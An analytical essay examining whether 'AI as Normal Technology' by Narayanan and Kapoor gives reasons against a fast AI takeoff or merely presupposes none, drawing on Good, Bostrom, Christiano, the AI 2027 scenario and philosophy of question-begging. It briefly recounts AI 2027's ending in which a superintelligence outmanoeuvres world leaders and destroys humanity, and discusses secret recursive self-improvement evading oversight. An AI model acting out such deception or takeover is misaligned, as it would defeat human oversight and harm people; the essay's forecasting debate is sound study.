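# Does the normal-technology view of AI argue against a fast takeoff, or assume there will be none?

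## The normal-technology view and the fast takeoff it rejects

"AI as normal technology" is the view that artificial intelligence is a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity and the internet, whose effects will reach society gradually, over decades, while people stay in control of it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University on 15 April 2025. They were arguing against a rival view, in which AI becomes something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps far more intelligent than people. Many versions of that rival view include a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months or a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff, but their grounds for doing so are less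 obvious.

Narayanan and Kapoor present the view as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. A reader might accept one part without the others, for example by agreeing that today's AI is a tool but doubting that it will remain one. They predict the median outcome and give no probabilities. They expect AI to have social effects that nobody foresees, as powerful technologies always have, so "normal" does not mean minor. In September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they conceded that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world.

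### Four stages between a discovery and its effects

The view centres on a long causal chain, which Narayanan and Kapoor divide into four stages: methods and capabilities, products, early adoption, and structural adaptation. The electrification of factories, their favourite historical case, went through all four.

The dynamo, a machine that turns motion into electric current, belongs to the stage of methods and capabilities because it made something new possible. Edison's first central generating station turned it into a product by selling power to customers. In the early adoption stage, factory owners bought that power, typically to run a motor in place of the steam engine, and saved rather little. The large gains came only with structural adaptation, when owners redesigned whole buildings around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained. The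 economic historian Paul David, whose account Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, found dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Edison's station opened.

In AI, a language model corresponds to the dynamo, and a chatbot or code editor is the product. An example of early adoption is OpenAI sending engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised advice about pesticides. Structural adaptation, in which firms and professions reorganise and laws change, can stall for a very long time. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

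They use the term "speed limit" for a constraint on how fast any one stage can move. Many of these limits are external bottlenecks, constraints outside the AI system, such as a clinical trial or a law, that a better-designed system does not remove. They attribute most of the delay to the later part of the chain, which they call diffusion, the process by which people and organisations take up a technology and reorganise around it. A takeoff, however, happens at the very start of the chain, among methods and capabilities.

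### From Good's explosion to Bostrom's clock

In this dispute, a fast takeoff means a rise in AI capability from roughly human level to far beyond it within months or a few years. Capability is what a system can do when tested, which is separate from how many people use it and what people let it control. A fast takeoff could in principle happen entirely inside one company's data centres before the public noticed much.

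The British statistician I. J. Good had the core of the idea by 1959. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* he wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur, with machines taking over all the problems of science and technology. His better-known 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (some bibliographies date it 1966), opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than its makers could, and that machine could design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument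 leaves open whether the explosion would take an afternoon or a century.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, supplied the timetable in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, summarises it, Bostrom started the clock at human-level machine intelligence and stopped it at radical superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, a fast one minutes to days. He modelled the speed with a simple ratio:

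rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise once machines reached human level, because success attracts money and attention. He expected it to rise more sharply after what he called the crossover, the point past which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. He thought recalcitrance would probably not rise enough to cancel this out, and might fall. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, without excluding a slow one. The person who wrote the reading group's own guide was not persuaded. They reconstructed the argument in ten steps and thought the weakest was the claim that quick progress before the crossover would either turn explosive by itself or bring the crossover close.

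The meaning of "fast takeoff" has since shifted. Most people who now warn of one mean a takeoff that lasts months or a few years, which Bostrom would have called moderate. Scenarios that last minutes to days are much easier to dismiss, but dismissing them does not rule out the newer ones. Speed still matters for the same practical reason. *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a post that grew out of a 2019 summer programme for AI safety researchers, summarises Bostrom's view that a slow takeoff should be reasonably safe because humanity would have time to coordinate and to work out how to make the machines' goals match its own.

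### Recursive self-improvement and superintelligence

Good's loop is now called recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better. Whether such a loop explodes depends on how strong the feedback is. *Superintelligence 6* supposes that Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and that Google's own staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This is a real feedback loop, but it is too weak for anyone to notice. In Bostrom's ratio of effort to difficulty, growth is linear if outside effort and difficulty are both constant. If the effort comes from the system and scales with its intelligence, growth becomes exponential, or faster than exponential if the difficulty also falls. Rising difficulty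 slows growth. RSI could therefore produce a fast takeoff, but someone could expect RSI and still doubt that the takeoff would be fast.

Superintelligence, the end point of a takeoff, is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans, or human organisations, at nearly all cognitive tasks. Including organisations sets a higher standard, because a machine could outperform any single scientist and still fall short of a university. Bostrom's model has a separate milestone for the point at which one AI system is as capable as all of human civilisation. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent. If they are right, a takeoff has no well-defined end point, though capability could still rise steeply.

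### Capability, output and power

Bostrom's measure was intelligence, which is hard to quantify. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed using world output, which statisticians already track. On his definition, which Kokotajlo quotes in a note for the research group AI Impacts, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. If the one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast. In a slow takeoff, an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling, and so on. Kokotajlo applied this test to estimates of gross world product back to prehistory, looking for fast takeoffs, in which the economy doubled in some number of years without having already doubled in four times as many. He found one clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and none since. There was probably an earlier one around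 the beginning of agriculture, but the data for that period are sparse.

Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be fast by ordinary standards. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy grows now. Christiano expected weaker AI systems to have already transformed the world by the time the strongest ones arrived. A person can reject fast takeoff on his definition and still expect an upheaval very different from the forty years factory owners spent rearranging their machines.

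There is a further difficulty with the yardstick. Output may lag so far behind capability that it gives hardly any notice. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* works with a toy case in which AI substitutes perfectly for human workers, so that total output is simply AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. With human output fixed at 1, the arithmetic goes like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth on the year before |
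|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| −3 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| −2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| −1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

AI output grows at the same rate throughout. An economist who watched only total output would see almost no sign of AI at year −3, but four years later would see the economy double within a year. Output rises by just under 100% in the four years up to year 0, so this smooth process narrowly fails Christiano's test and counts as a fast takeoff. Perfect substitution is a strong assumption, and nobody who believes in the four stages would grant it. Adding the bottlenecks back would further lengthen the lag between what AI can do and its effect on economic output.

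For this reason some forecasters went back to measuring capability. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* defines the length of a takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Because this measures what AI could do, a takeoff can finish before any employer has changed anything. The author gave roughly even odds that the interval would be shorter than three years if human-level AI arrives by 2100, and warned that the numbers were still changing.

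Power, the ability to shape events, is a third quantity, and it need not track the other two. Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of fast takeoff, told Christiano that he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. In that scenario, AI would become powerful without first speeding up economic growth. Power can also lag capability if people deny a very capable system the networks, money and machinery it needs to act. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and they argue that power is what matters for AI's effects and that "intelligence" is a poor guide to it.

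Evidence about one of these quantities does not automatically apply to the others. For example, productivity figures stayed flat for forty years after Edison, which is evidence about output but not direct evidence about how quickly dynamos improved during that time.

### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known fast scenario, appeared on 3 April 2025, twelve days before the essay. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had earlier checked Christiano's definition against history, had since worked at OpenAI and left. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, rewrote the text to make it engaging. The other authors are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the forecaster Eli Lifland.

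In *AI 2027*, the company OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. The paper tracks this with a "progress multiplier", the speed of algorithmic progress with AI help divided by the speed without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week of research achieves what would otherwise take a week and a half, including the time for running experiments. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. In March 2027 the company has a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task its best engineers can, but much faster and more cheaply. It runs 200,000 copies, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. Over the course of 2027 its AIs go from mostly being able to do a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at all tasks. *AI 2027* gave this pace as roughly a median guess and said it could plausibly be up to five times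 slower or faster, a range from about ten weeks to five years. In one of the scenario's two endings, as the Irish Examiner summarised it, a superintelligence outfoxes the world's leaders and destroys humanity.

The story does include bottlenecks. That enormous workforce of coders raises the multiplier only to 4, because experiments take time and extra coding labour brings diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also explain that research with a high multiplier reaches its limits sooner. If ordinary research would reach a plateau after five to ten years, research at a hundred times the speed would reach it after 18 to 37 days. The US Department of Defense wants OpenBrain's systems in late 2026 but integrates them slowly because of its procurement rules, and OpenBrain keeps its strongest model of early 2027 from the public. Because the fast progress is in capability inside one company,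 the story could still unfold even if much of the friction that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is real.

The forecast dates have moved later since publication. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 was the authors' single most likely year for human-level AI and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. The Irish Examiner reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for AI that codes autonomously. In August 2026, on the podcast AXRP, Lifland described the scenario as an attempt to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, which is a weaker claim than calling it likely. None of this is evidence against a fast takeoff, because a takeoff that starts later could be just as fast.

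Alexander and his *AI 2027* co-authors became the main critics of the normal-technology view, and Alexander, the most prominent of them, published a long response to it. The exchange has been friendly, and in 2025 the two camps were drafting a joint statement of what they agree on. But they have trouble agreeing on what counts as an answer to questions about the future. When the *AI 2027* side asks what the world will look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that it will look pretty much like 2025. They decline to write a scenario for 2035 or 2045 because they think the exercise makes sense only within the other side's worldview. They write that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts about the technology itself proved "eerily accurate", while his forecasts about its social effects mostly did not. This fits their claim that effects are harder to predict than capabilities, but Kokotajlo, whose record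 on capabilities they praise, is also forecasting a takeoff in capabilities. It is unclear how much his record supports that forecast, since he and his co-authors warn that the forecast is much less grounded after 2026, when they expect AI-accelerated research to start changing the trends.

### A rejection in a subordinate clause

Narayanan and Kapoor mention fast takeoff by name near the end of their introduction. Just before that, they say that they will describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's, that progress will not stop there, and that they do not know what comes next. They add that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about an industrial world but futile to try to predict computers. They then say they see no need to look further ahead because they "reject 'fast takeoff' scenarios", a phrase they do not define there. In that sentence,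 they use the rejection as a premise to explain why they stop where they do, and they give no reason for it.

In the note to readers that follows, they write that the essay has the unusual goal of "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition", and they do not try to answer the literature on superintelligence point by point. That is legitimate, but it leaves unclear what supports their rejection of a fast takeoff. The essay may contain reasons to think that capability will not rise that fast, which critics can test. Or its reasons may show only that effects would be slow even if capability rose very fast. That would be an irrelevance claim, on which a fast takeoff is possible but would not matter much. Or the rejection may be a posit, a claim that the position relies on without giving reasons for it, in which case the essay gives readers who expect a fast takeoff no reason to change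 their minds.

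## Whether the authors argue against fast takeoff, set it aside or exclude it

To judge whether Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay gives a reason to reject a fast takeoff, we can ask which of its premises an undecided reader could accept without first deciding whether a fast takeoff is likely. An argument begs the question if it relies on premises that this reader could accept only after deciding. The reactions of readers who have already made up their minds are less informative, since they will tend to agree or disagree with the essay whether or not it gives such a reason.

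### When a premise gives independent support

To beg the question is to argue from a premise that assumes the conclusion. In the crudest cases, the premise simply restates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives an example from the logician Richard Whately, in which unlimited free speech is good for the state because the community benefits when everyone can speak without limit. In other cases, a single word contains the disputed claim. Someone who argues that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder will not persuade a person who regards execution as justified killing, since that person will not accept the word. "Normal" carries the same risk. If calling AI a normal technology already means that its capabilities will not undergo runaway growth, its normality cannot be evidence against a fast takeoff.

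A circular argument can be logically valid, as "it is raining, therefore it is raining" is. Walton (2006), in *Epistemic and Dialectical Models of Begging the Question*, argues that its fault is failing to serve what he calls the probative function of an argument, which is to give a doubter a reason to accept the conclusion. The doubter can accept one of the premises only by relying on the conclusion. Walton distinguishes equivalency circularity, where the premise and conclusion are the same proposition, from dependency circularity, where they differ but the premise needs the conclusion for its support. If the normal-technology view is circular anywhere, it is probably through dependency, which is much harder to spot.

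The philosopher Crispin Wright studied a closely related fault, which he called failure of warrant transmission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) explains it with his example of indistinguishable twins, Jessica and Jocelyn. You see a girl who looks just like Jessica, conclude that she is Jessica, and infer that she is not Jocelyn. The inference is valid but useless, since her looks tell you that she is Jessica only if you already have some reason to think that she is not Jocelyn. If your evidence is instead a passport in Jessica's name, the same inference works, because Jocelyn would have a different passport.

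Even if AI's spread so far resembles the early spread of electricity, this doesn't show that AI will follow electricity's course and avoid a fast takeoff. *AI 2027*, which describes a fast takeoff, also begins with a stretch of fairly ordinary adoption. To tell the two futures apart, we would need evidence that differs between them, such as a measurement of how far AI research slows down when experiments are scarce. Good evidence that AI research cannot accelerate would count against a takeoff, but the comparison with electricity would add nothing to it.

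Philosophers disagree about whether begging the question is a failure to persuade or a failure to justify. Sgaravatti (2013), in *Petitio Principii*, reports that Frank Jackson distinguished a pragmatic sense, which concerns arguments as moves in a debate, from an epistemic one, which concerns what a person has reason to believe. Jackson also suggested that arguing has a purpose besides rationally convincing the other party, though Vilaró rejects this in *A Pragmatic Definition of the Begging the Question Fallacy*. If Jackson is right, an essay that converts no believer in takeoff could still achieve something. On Sgaravatti's own account, an argument is circular for someone if, given their evidence, they would need a justified belief in the conclusion before they could have a justified belief in the premises. The same argument can therefore be circular for one reader and good for another.

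A premise gives independent support for rejecting fast takeoff if it bears on takeoff and an undecided reader could come to accept it on the evidence, without settling the question of takeoff first. The reader should be undecided because requiring premises that a convinced believer in takeoff would grant is too strict, while settling for premises that Narayanan and Kapoor's admirers would grant is too lenient. An undecided reader could easily accept that "factories took forty years to reorganise around the dynamo", but this concerns what happens once a capability exists, so it doesn't bear on takeoff. "AI research depends on experiments that faster thinking cannot hurry" can be checked in the same way and does bear on takeoff, whether or not it is true. "AI is a tool" gives no independent support if it means that AI will always remain one.

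### Two routes to slow effects

Let T stand for a fast takeoff and S for slow effects, meaning that AI transforms society over decades. Anyone's confidence in S then has two parts:

P(S) = P(T) × P(S given T) + P(not T) × P(S given not T)

Suppose a reader puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 0.3 and the chance of slow effects without one at 0.95. If the reader thinks effects would probably be slow even after a takeoff, and puts P(S given T) at 0.9, then P(S), the overall chance of slow effects, is 0.27 + 0.665 = 0.935. If the reader thinks a takeoff would remove most of the obstacles, and puts P(S given T) at 0.2, then P(S) is 0.06 + 0.665 = 0.725. The numbers are illustrative, since Narayanan and Kapoor give no probabilities. The table also varies the chance of a takeoff.

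| Chance of a fast takeoff | P(S) if P(S given T) is 0.9 | P(S) if P(S given T) is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.913 |
| 0.3 | 0.935 | 0.725 |
| 0.7 | 0.915 | 0.425 |

When P(S given T), the probability of slow effects given a takeoff, is 0.9, a takeoff hardly changes how likely slow effects are. Raising the probability of a takeoff by ten percentage points lowers the probability of slow effects by only half a point. When P(S given T) is 0.2, the same increase lowers it by seven and a half points.

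A person can therefore be more than 90% confident of slow effects because they think a takeoff is very unlikely, or because they think it would not change much, and these beliefs need different evidence. Evidence for a low P(T) would come from what limits AI research and how far automation could remove those limits. Evidence for a high P(S given T) would have to show that hospitals, courts and firms would still change slowly when faced with AI far more capable than any they have dealt with. The history of electricity most directly supports a high P(S given not T), because electrical technology did not automate its own improvement. Using it to support a high P(S given T) would require explaining why it carries over to a takeoff.

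Someone could also claim only that P(S given not T) is high and leave the rest open. That would be a scope condition, which states the circumstances in which a framework should hold. It is the safest of these positions, but the least useful to a reader who wants to know whether a takeoff is coming.

### April 2025: "arbitrarily sped up"

All three positions have some basis in Narayanan and Kapoor's writing. They open Part I of the essay by asking whether AI progress will be gradual or will come in jumps, perhaps even in a technological singularity. They discuss adoption and diffusion first, and have already reached their conclusion about effects when they return to invention. They write that their argument is "applicable even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because benefits and risks come mainly from deploying AI. The speed of progress in methods is therefore "not directly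 relevant to the question of impacts". A few pages earlier, they granted that sudden improvements in methods are "certainly possible".

This is an irrelevance claim, which depends on P(S given T) being high. Narayanan and Kapoor add a discussion of limits on methods, where they give reasons against fast progress: researchers herd around popular ideas, computing power is expensive, and companies have begun to share less of what they learn. An undecided reader could look into any of these. They allow that recursive self-improvement (RSI) in methods may be possible and could bring "unbounded speedups", but they think automation is more likely to increase gradually than in one discontinuous moment.

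The essay argues against a fast takeoff, but its authors treat the argument as optional and hedge it with "perhaps" and "more likely" rather than rejecting a fast takeoff outright. A reader could agree with every sentence of that passage and still put the chance of a fast takeoff at 0.3.

The rejection in the introduction instead states what Wright calls a presupposition of an inquiry, which is something you can't doubt beforehand without also having to doubt the significance of the inquiry, whatever its result. Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of a world with advanced AI presupposes, in this sense, that no takeoff comes first. Another of Wright's examples, which Sgaravatti discusses, has the same structure. I intend to walk to Lot 15 and drive home, so I will drive home, so my car will still be in Lot 15 when I get there. The plan is sensible, but my having made it is no evidence that the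 car will still be there.

### The critics' charge

In mid-2025, Scott Alexander published a long response, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group expected AI to start recursively improving itself within two to ten years, and thought this would make most of the essay's judgements about what AI cannot do irrelevant. They called self-improvement their "key point of disagreement" with the essay and complained that it was "something of a sideshow" there. They also thought the essay's case for slow real-world learning amounted to an unjustified assumption that future AI will never learn from much less data than today's AI or people do.

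The critics' best point concerns the contrast between gradual automation and a single discontinuous moment. They agree that there will be no such moment, and their own model has no discontinuities. But an exponential curve is continuous and can still rise very steeply, which they compare to the face of Mount Everest. This is a serious problem for the April passage. A takeoff that lasts months or a few years can be smooth throughout, so an argument that progress will be continuous does not count against it. Narayanan and Kapoor would also need to argue that automation will be slow.

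It is still too strong to say that "AI as Normal Technology" merely assumes there will be no takeoff, because it offers reasons about herding and computing power. The critics' response is not much better argued. It refers readers to two forecasts published elsewhere for why self-improvement will come soon and go far, and it describes the critics' strongest answer as their "entire corpus". Those forecasts may be good, but an undecided person who read only the essay and the response would find two confident positions and few independent reasons for either. This leaves open which side has the burden of proof.

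### September 2025: "almost tautological"

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their September 2025 guide, though they declined to go point by point. They called Alexander's response a good-faith effort that "mostly talks past us", because his cruxes were not theirs, and gave RSI as their first example. They admitted that they could have been much more explicit about RSI, then argued that it would not lead to superintelligence because better technical design cannot overcome the external bottlenecks to "building and deploying" powerful AI. Bottlenecks to building AI would slow capability itself, not only its effects. Unlike the irrelevance claim, this is therefore an argument against a takeoff that reaches superintelligence, and it is more direct than anything in the April essay. Undecided readers can assess it by asking whether such bottlenecks exist and how limiting they are.

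Elsewhere in the guide, they restate the thesis as true "even in the face of hypothetical developments such as self-improvement in AI capabilities". In April they had written about methods progressing arbitrarily fast, and here they extend the point to capabilities. They expect slow timelines because they think effects will be gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly, not because they think capabilities will hit a wall. They add that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's confidence in their view.

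A footnote on RSI complicates this. In it, the authors acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI is achieved". They therefore accept that RSI would be some reason to doubt that AI's effects will be slow, which it would not be if fast progress made no difference to those effects. In the notation above, P(S) is lower with RSI than without it. They do not say how much lower, and the irrelevance claim would survive a fall from 0.95 to 0.9 almost intact, but not a fall to 0.2.

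In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reduce the normal-technology thesis to the claim that a long causal chain connects AI capability to its effects, with many points at which people can intervene. They write that anyone who shares this understanding subscribes to the thesis. Many people do share it, and to them the thesis looks "almost tautological". Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call it "a very weak claim", but they think it worth stating because it contrasts with the superintelligence worldview. They observe that two worldviews can contradict each other even if each seems tautological to the people who hold it.

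The claim that AI changes society only when people use it, and that this takes several steps, may be good sociology, but it does not help the case against takeoff. It is nearly beyond dispute, and it is compatible with *AI 2027*, where the first user is the company that builds the AI. A claim strong enough to exclude that scenario would be far from a tautology. The rejection of fast takeoff must therefore rest on some further premise. One candidate is that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, which Narayanan and Kapoor list among the "few basic premises" of their case. Readers are meant to accept this premise before the arguments about the economy and safety begin.

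Narayanan and Kapoor use "worldview" to mean a set of mutually reinforcing assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, tools, predictions and possibly values. This does explain some of the misreading of their essay. They had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander replied that there was no reason for evolution on the savanna to have perfected human forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly complain about this reply, because a section of their essay had argued that human ability depends on learning and tools, including AI, and is not fixed by biology.

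It is a weaker answer to the charge about takeoff. If each part of a worldview is convincing only to people who accept the other parts, an outsider like Walton's doubter has no reason to accept any part first. Such a person needs evidence that both camps agree in advance to count. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to see this, since they have joined several efforts to find indicators that could decide between the two views. They also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into an early warning system for capabilities that could transform whole domains.

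In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also say that because the parts of their worldview are so closely connected, they think that if they are wrong, they will more likely be wrong "wholesale" than slightly. If so, a faulty assumption about takeoff could invalidate much more than one forecast.

### November 2025: the joint statement

On 12 November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), including Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen from the AI 2027 camp, published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine Asterisk. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, had brought the group together and written the first draft. The statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where three of the authors looked for near-term predictions on which the camps strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none.

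Their most important points of agreement concern "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They describe it as "humans in the cloud", meaning AI systems that can learn, adapt, generalise to new situations, act autonomously and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans. Such systems could do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. First, they agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI exists. The *AI 2027* authors add in a footnote that it might stop being normal somewhat earlier, as AI gets close to that level.

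Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that if strong AGI is "developed and deployed" in the next decade, "things would not ...", and their own view would be one that "has failed and/or is no longer useful". They do not expect this, because they regard AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. They think building it will take a feedback loop with the real world, which limits the pace, and that companies will not produce it in the lab by, for instance, making language models larger. If strong AGI came more gradually, their framework might remain helpful along the way, though they consider the endpoint too far off to foresee or plan for.

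The concession covers only strong AGI that people both develop and deploy within about ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor do not concede that RSI, or a very capable system locked inside a laboratory, would end normality. But if T means a takeoff that produces strong AGI which people then use, they have accepted that P(S given T) is low. They can no longer argue that such a takeoff would not matter, so their confidence in slow effects now depends on P(T) being low, at least for this decade.

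The first agreement is just as useful to an undecided reader, because it shows which evidence cannot settle the dispute. In the Asterisk statement, both camps think it possible that AI will match or beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Neither would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. Both also think that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* camp only barely thinks so, with medians of 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. High test scores therefore do not refute the normal-technology view, and clumsy assistants and slow adoption do not refute the view in *AI 2027*. Both sides predict several more years of normality, so those years would not show which side is right.

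Both sides also agree that rapid improvements in capability, if they happened in secret, would be dangerous and "potentially catastrophic", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the speed of progress does not matter much. They agree on this even though they disagree about what RSI would bring. The *AI 2027* side expects an "intelligence explosion", while Narayanan and Kapoor expect other factors, such as a lack of real-world data, to hold it back. Both sides consider secrecy dangerous because it would get in the way of oversight and coordination, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's usual emphasis on institutions. But this danger arises from development inside a company, before anything has spread through society, whereas in April Narayanan and Kapoor had located risks primarily in deployment.

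### July 2026: "unless and until"

Narayanan maintained the irrelevance claim in 2026. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he attributed the slow pace to the many bottlenecks between a rise in capability and its effects. He expected those effects, good or bad, to play out over decades. Mounk agreed about the speed but distinguished it from the eventual scale of the change, and Narayanan replied that this was where some critics disagree with him. The distinction also matters for the formula above, because S concerns only speed. A reader could be nearly certain of S and still doubt that people will remain in control at the end of those decades.

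In July 2026 Narayanan gave a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, which he published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). At the start of the talk he limited the framework's scope, describing it as correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement (RSI) as an example of what might cause one. In April 2025 he and Kapoor had used the rejection of fast takeoff as a reason not to look further ahead, and in September 2025 they had written that the AI community was "nowhere close to RSI". In the keynote he told AI researchers to take RSI seriously and asked them to suppose that a company achieved it within the next year.

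The supposition did not worry him. He saw RSI, humanlike AI, AI that can do economically valuable work, and superintelligence as four separate dimensions of progress, none of which implies any other. An announcement of RSI might mean anything from automated tinkering with a model's settings to a replacement for the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas go into AI. He called RSI "achievable in the lab" but denied that it, or any other milestone a company could reach in a lab, would suddenly put people out of work.

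The exception and the reassurance are in tension. If RSI would leave the effects of AI looking much as they do now, it is a poor example of a discontinuity that ends the framework. Narayanan's full wording eases the tension a little, because he limits the exception to a discontinuity that "leads to future impacts looking very different from past impacts". But then the exception says only that the framework holds until AI's effects stop following it, which nobody could dispute. The only substantive claim is the other one, that no laboratory milestone will have such effects by itself.

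### Whether the positions fit together

Narayanan and Kapoor have rejected fast takeoff, argued that very fast progress would not change much, and exempted a future discontinuity from their framework. These statements can be consistent, depending on what kind of fast progress each one is about. For example, they could think any fast takeoff unlikely, expect most forms of it to change little, and still accept that their framework does not cover an extreme discontinuity.

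On the most charitable reading, Narayanan and Kapoor's statements are about different things. They think very fast progress in *methods*, including RSI in a laboratory, would not matter much. They reject the idea that *capability* at consequential real-world tasks will jump from human level to far beyond it, because they think AI acquires such capability through use, which takes time. The exemption covers the case where they are wrong about this and strong AGI arrives quickly after all. The claims in *AI as Normal Technology* then apply only to the world up to that point.

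One account of an earlier interview with Narayanan supports this reading. A participant in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, took him to mean that he does not expect AI to remain narrow and tool-like forever, but expects AGI later than most people do and only after extensive use of AI in the real world. By the same account, he said he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Since he named a condition for giving up his view, he is not simply assuming it.

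This reading also shows how much the irrelevance claim depends on something else. Let M stand for very fast progress in methods, and keep T for a takeoff in capability. Then:

P(S given M) = P(T given M) × P(S given T and M) + P(not T given M) × P(S given not T and M)

Given the concession in Asterisk, 0.2 is a reasonable illustrative figure for the probability of slow effects after a takeoff that leads to deployed strong AGI, and 0.95 can stand for the probability without one. If fast methods lead to such a takeoff only one time in ten, P(S given M) is 0.02 + 0.855 = 0.875, and Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that the speed of methods hardly matters. If fast methods lead to one six times in ten, the figure is 0.12 + 0.38 = 0.5. "It does not matter how fast methods improve" is therefore partly a claim about takeoff. It holds only if fast methods do not turn into fast capability, which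 Narayanan and Kapoor support with their argument about learning from the real world. An undecided reader can examine that argument without first taking a position on takeoff, so it gives independent support if it is sound.

But Narayanan and Kapoor do not themselves separate methods from capability. They combine the two in the first of their four stages, and in the guide they say that the thesis would still hold if AI improved its own capabilities. On that stronger version, AI could become vastly more capable within a year or two and its effects would still take decades. Given the Asterisk statement, they can defend this for strong AGI only by arguing that people would have such a system but hold back from deploying it.

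## The argument from slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even from rapidly improving AI, mainly because people and organisations take decades to adapt to a powerful new technology. In a post of May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan write that their view of the labour market rests on the speed of diffusion. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI affects society when people deploy it, not when a company develops it.
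2. To deploy it widely, people have to build products, form new habits, reorganise firms and change laws.
3. People do these things at human speed, which for earlier general-purpose technologies meant decades.
4. Better models do not make people do them any faster.

If all four are true, AI's effects will be slow however fast the models improve.

Slow diffusion does not directly limit how fast the models improve. A reader could accept every premise of the argument and still expect some company to go from human-level AI to something far beyond it by next summer. Slow diffusion could affect a takeoff only indirectly. AI may have to learn some skills on the job, in which case slow adoption would slow capability too. A slide in a World Bank talk on Kapoor and Narayanan's essay reads "Adoption puts a speed limit on innovation", but that is a separate claim about how AI learns and needs its own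 evidence. Slow sales could also leave AI companies short of money for computing power. This had not happened to Anthropic by early 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025.

So the argument is about effects. History supports the premise about human speed well. The premise that better models do not help is much harder to support, and without it the argument no longer applies to a takeoff.

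### Factories and hospitals

The main historical support for slow diffusion is that factory owners took forty years to get large gains from electricity. At first they replaced the steam engine and changed nothing else. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan compares this step to the hope that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for human workers. The steam engine had driven all the machines through gears and belts, and owners who kept that layout missed electricity's real advantage, its ability to deliver power anywhere in the building. Owners learned to use this advantage only through experiments across many industries.

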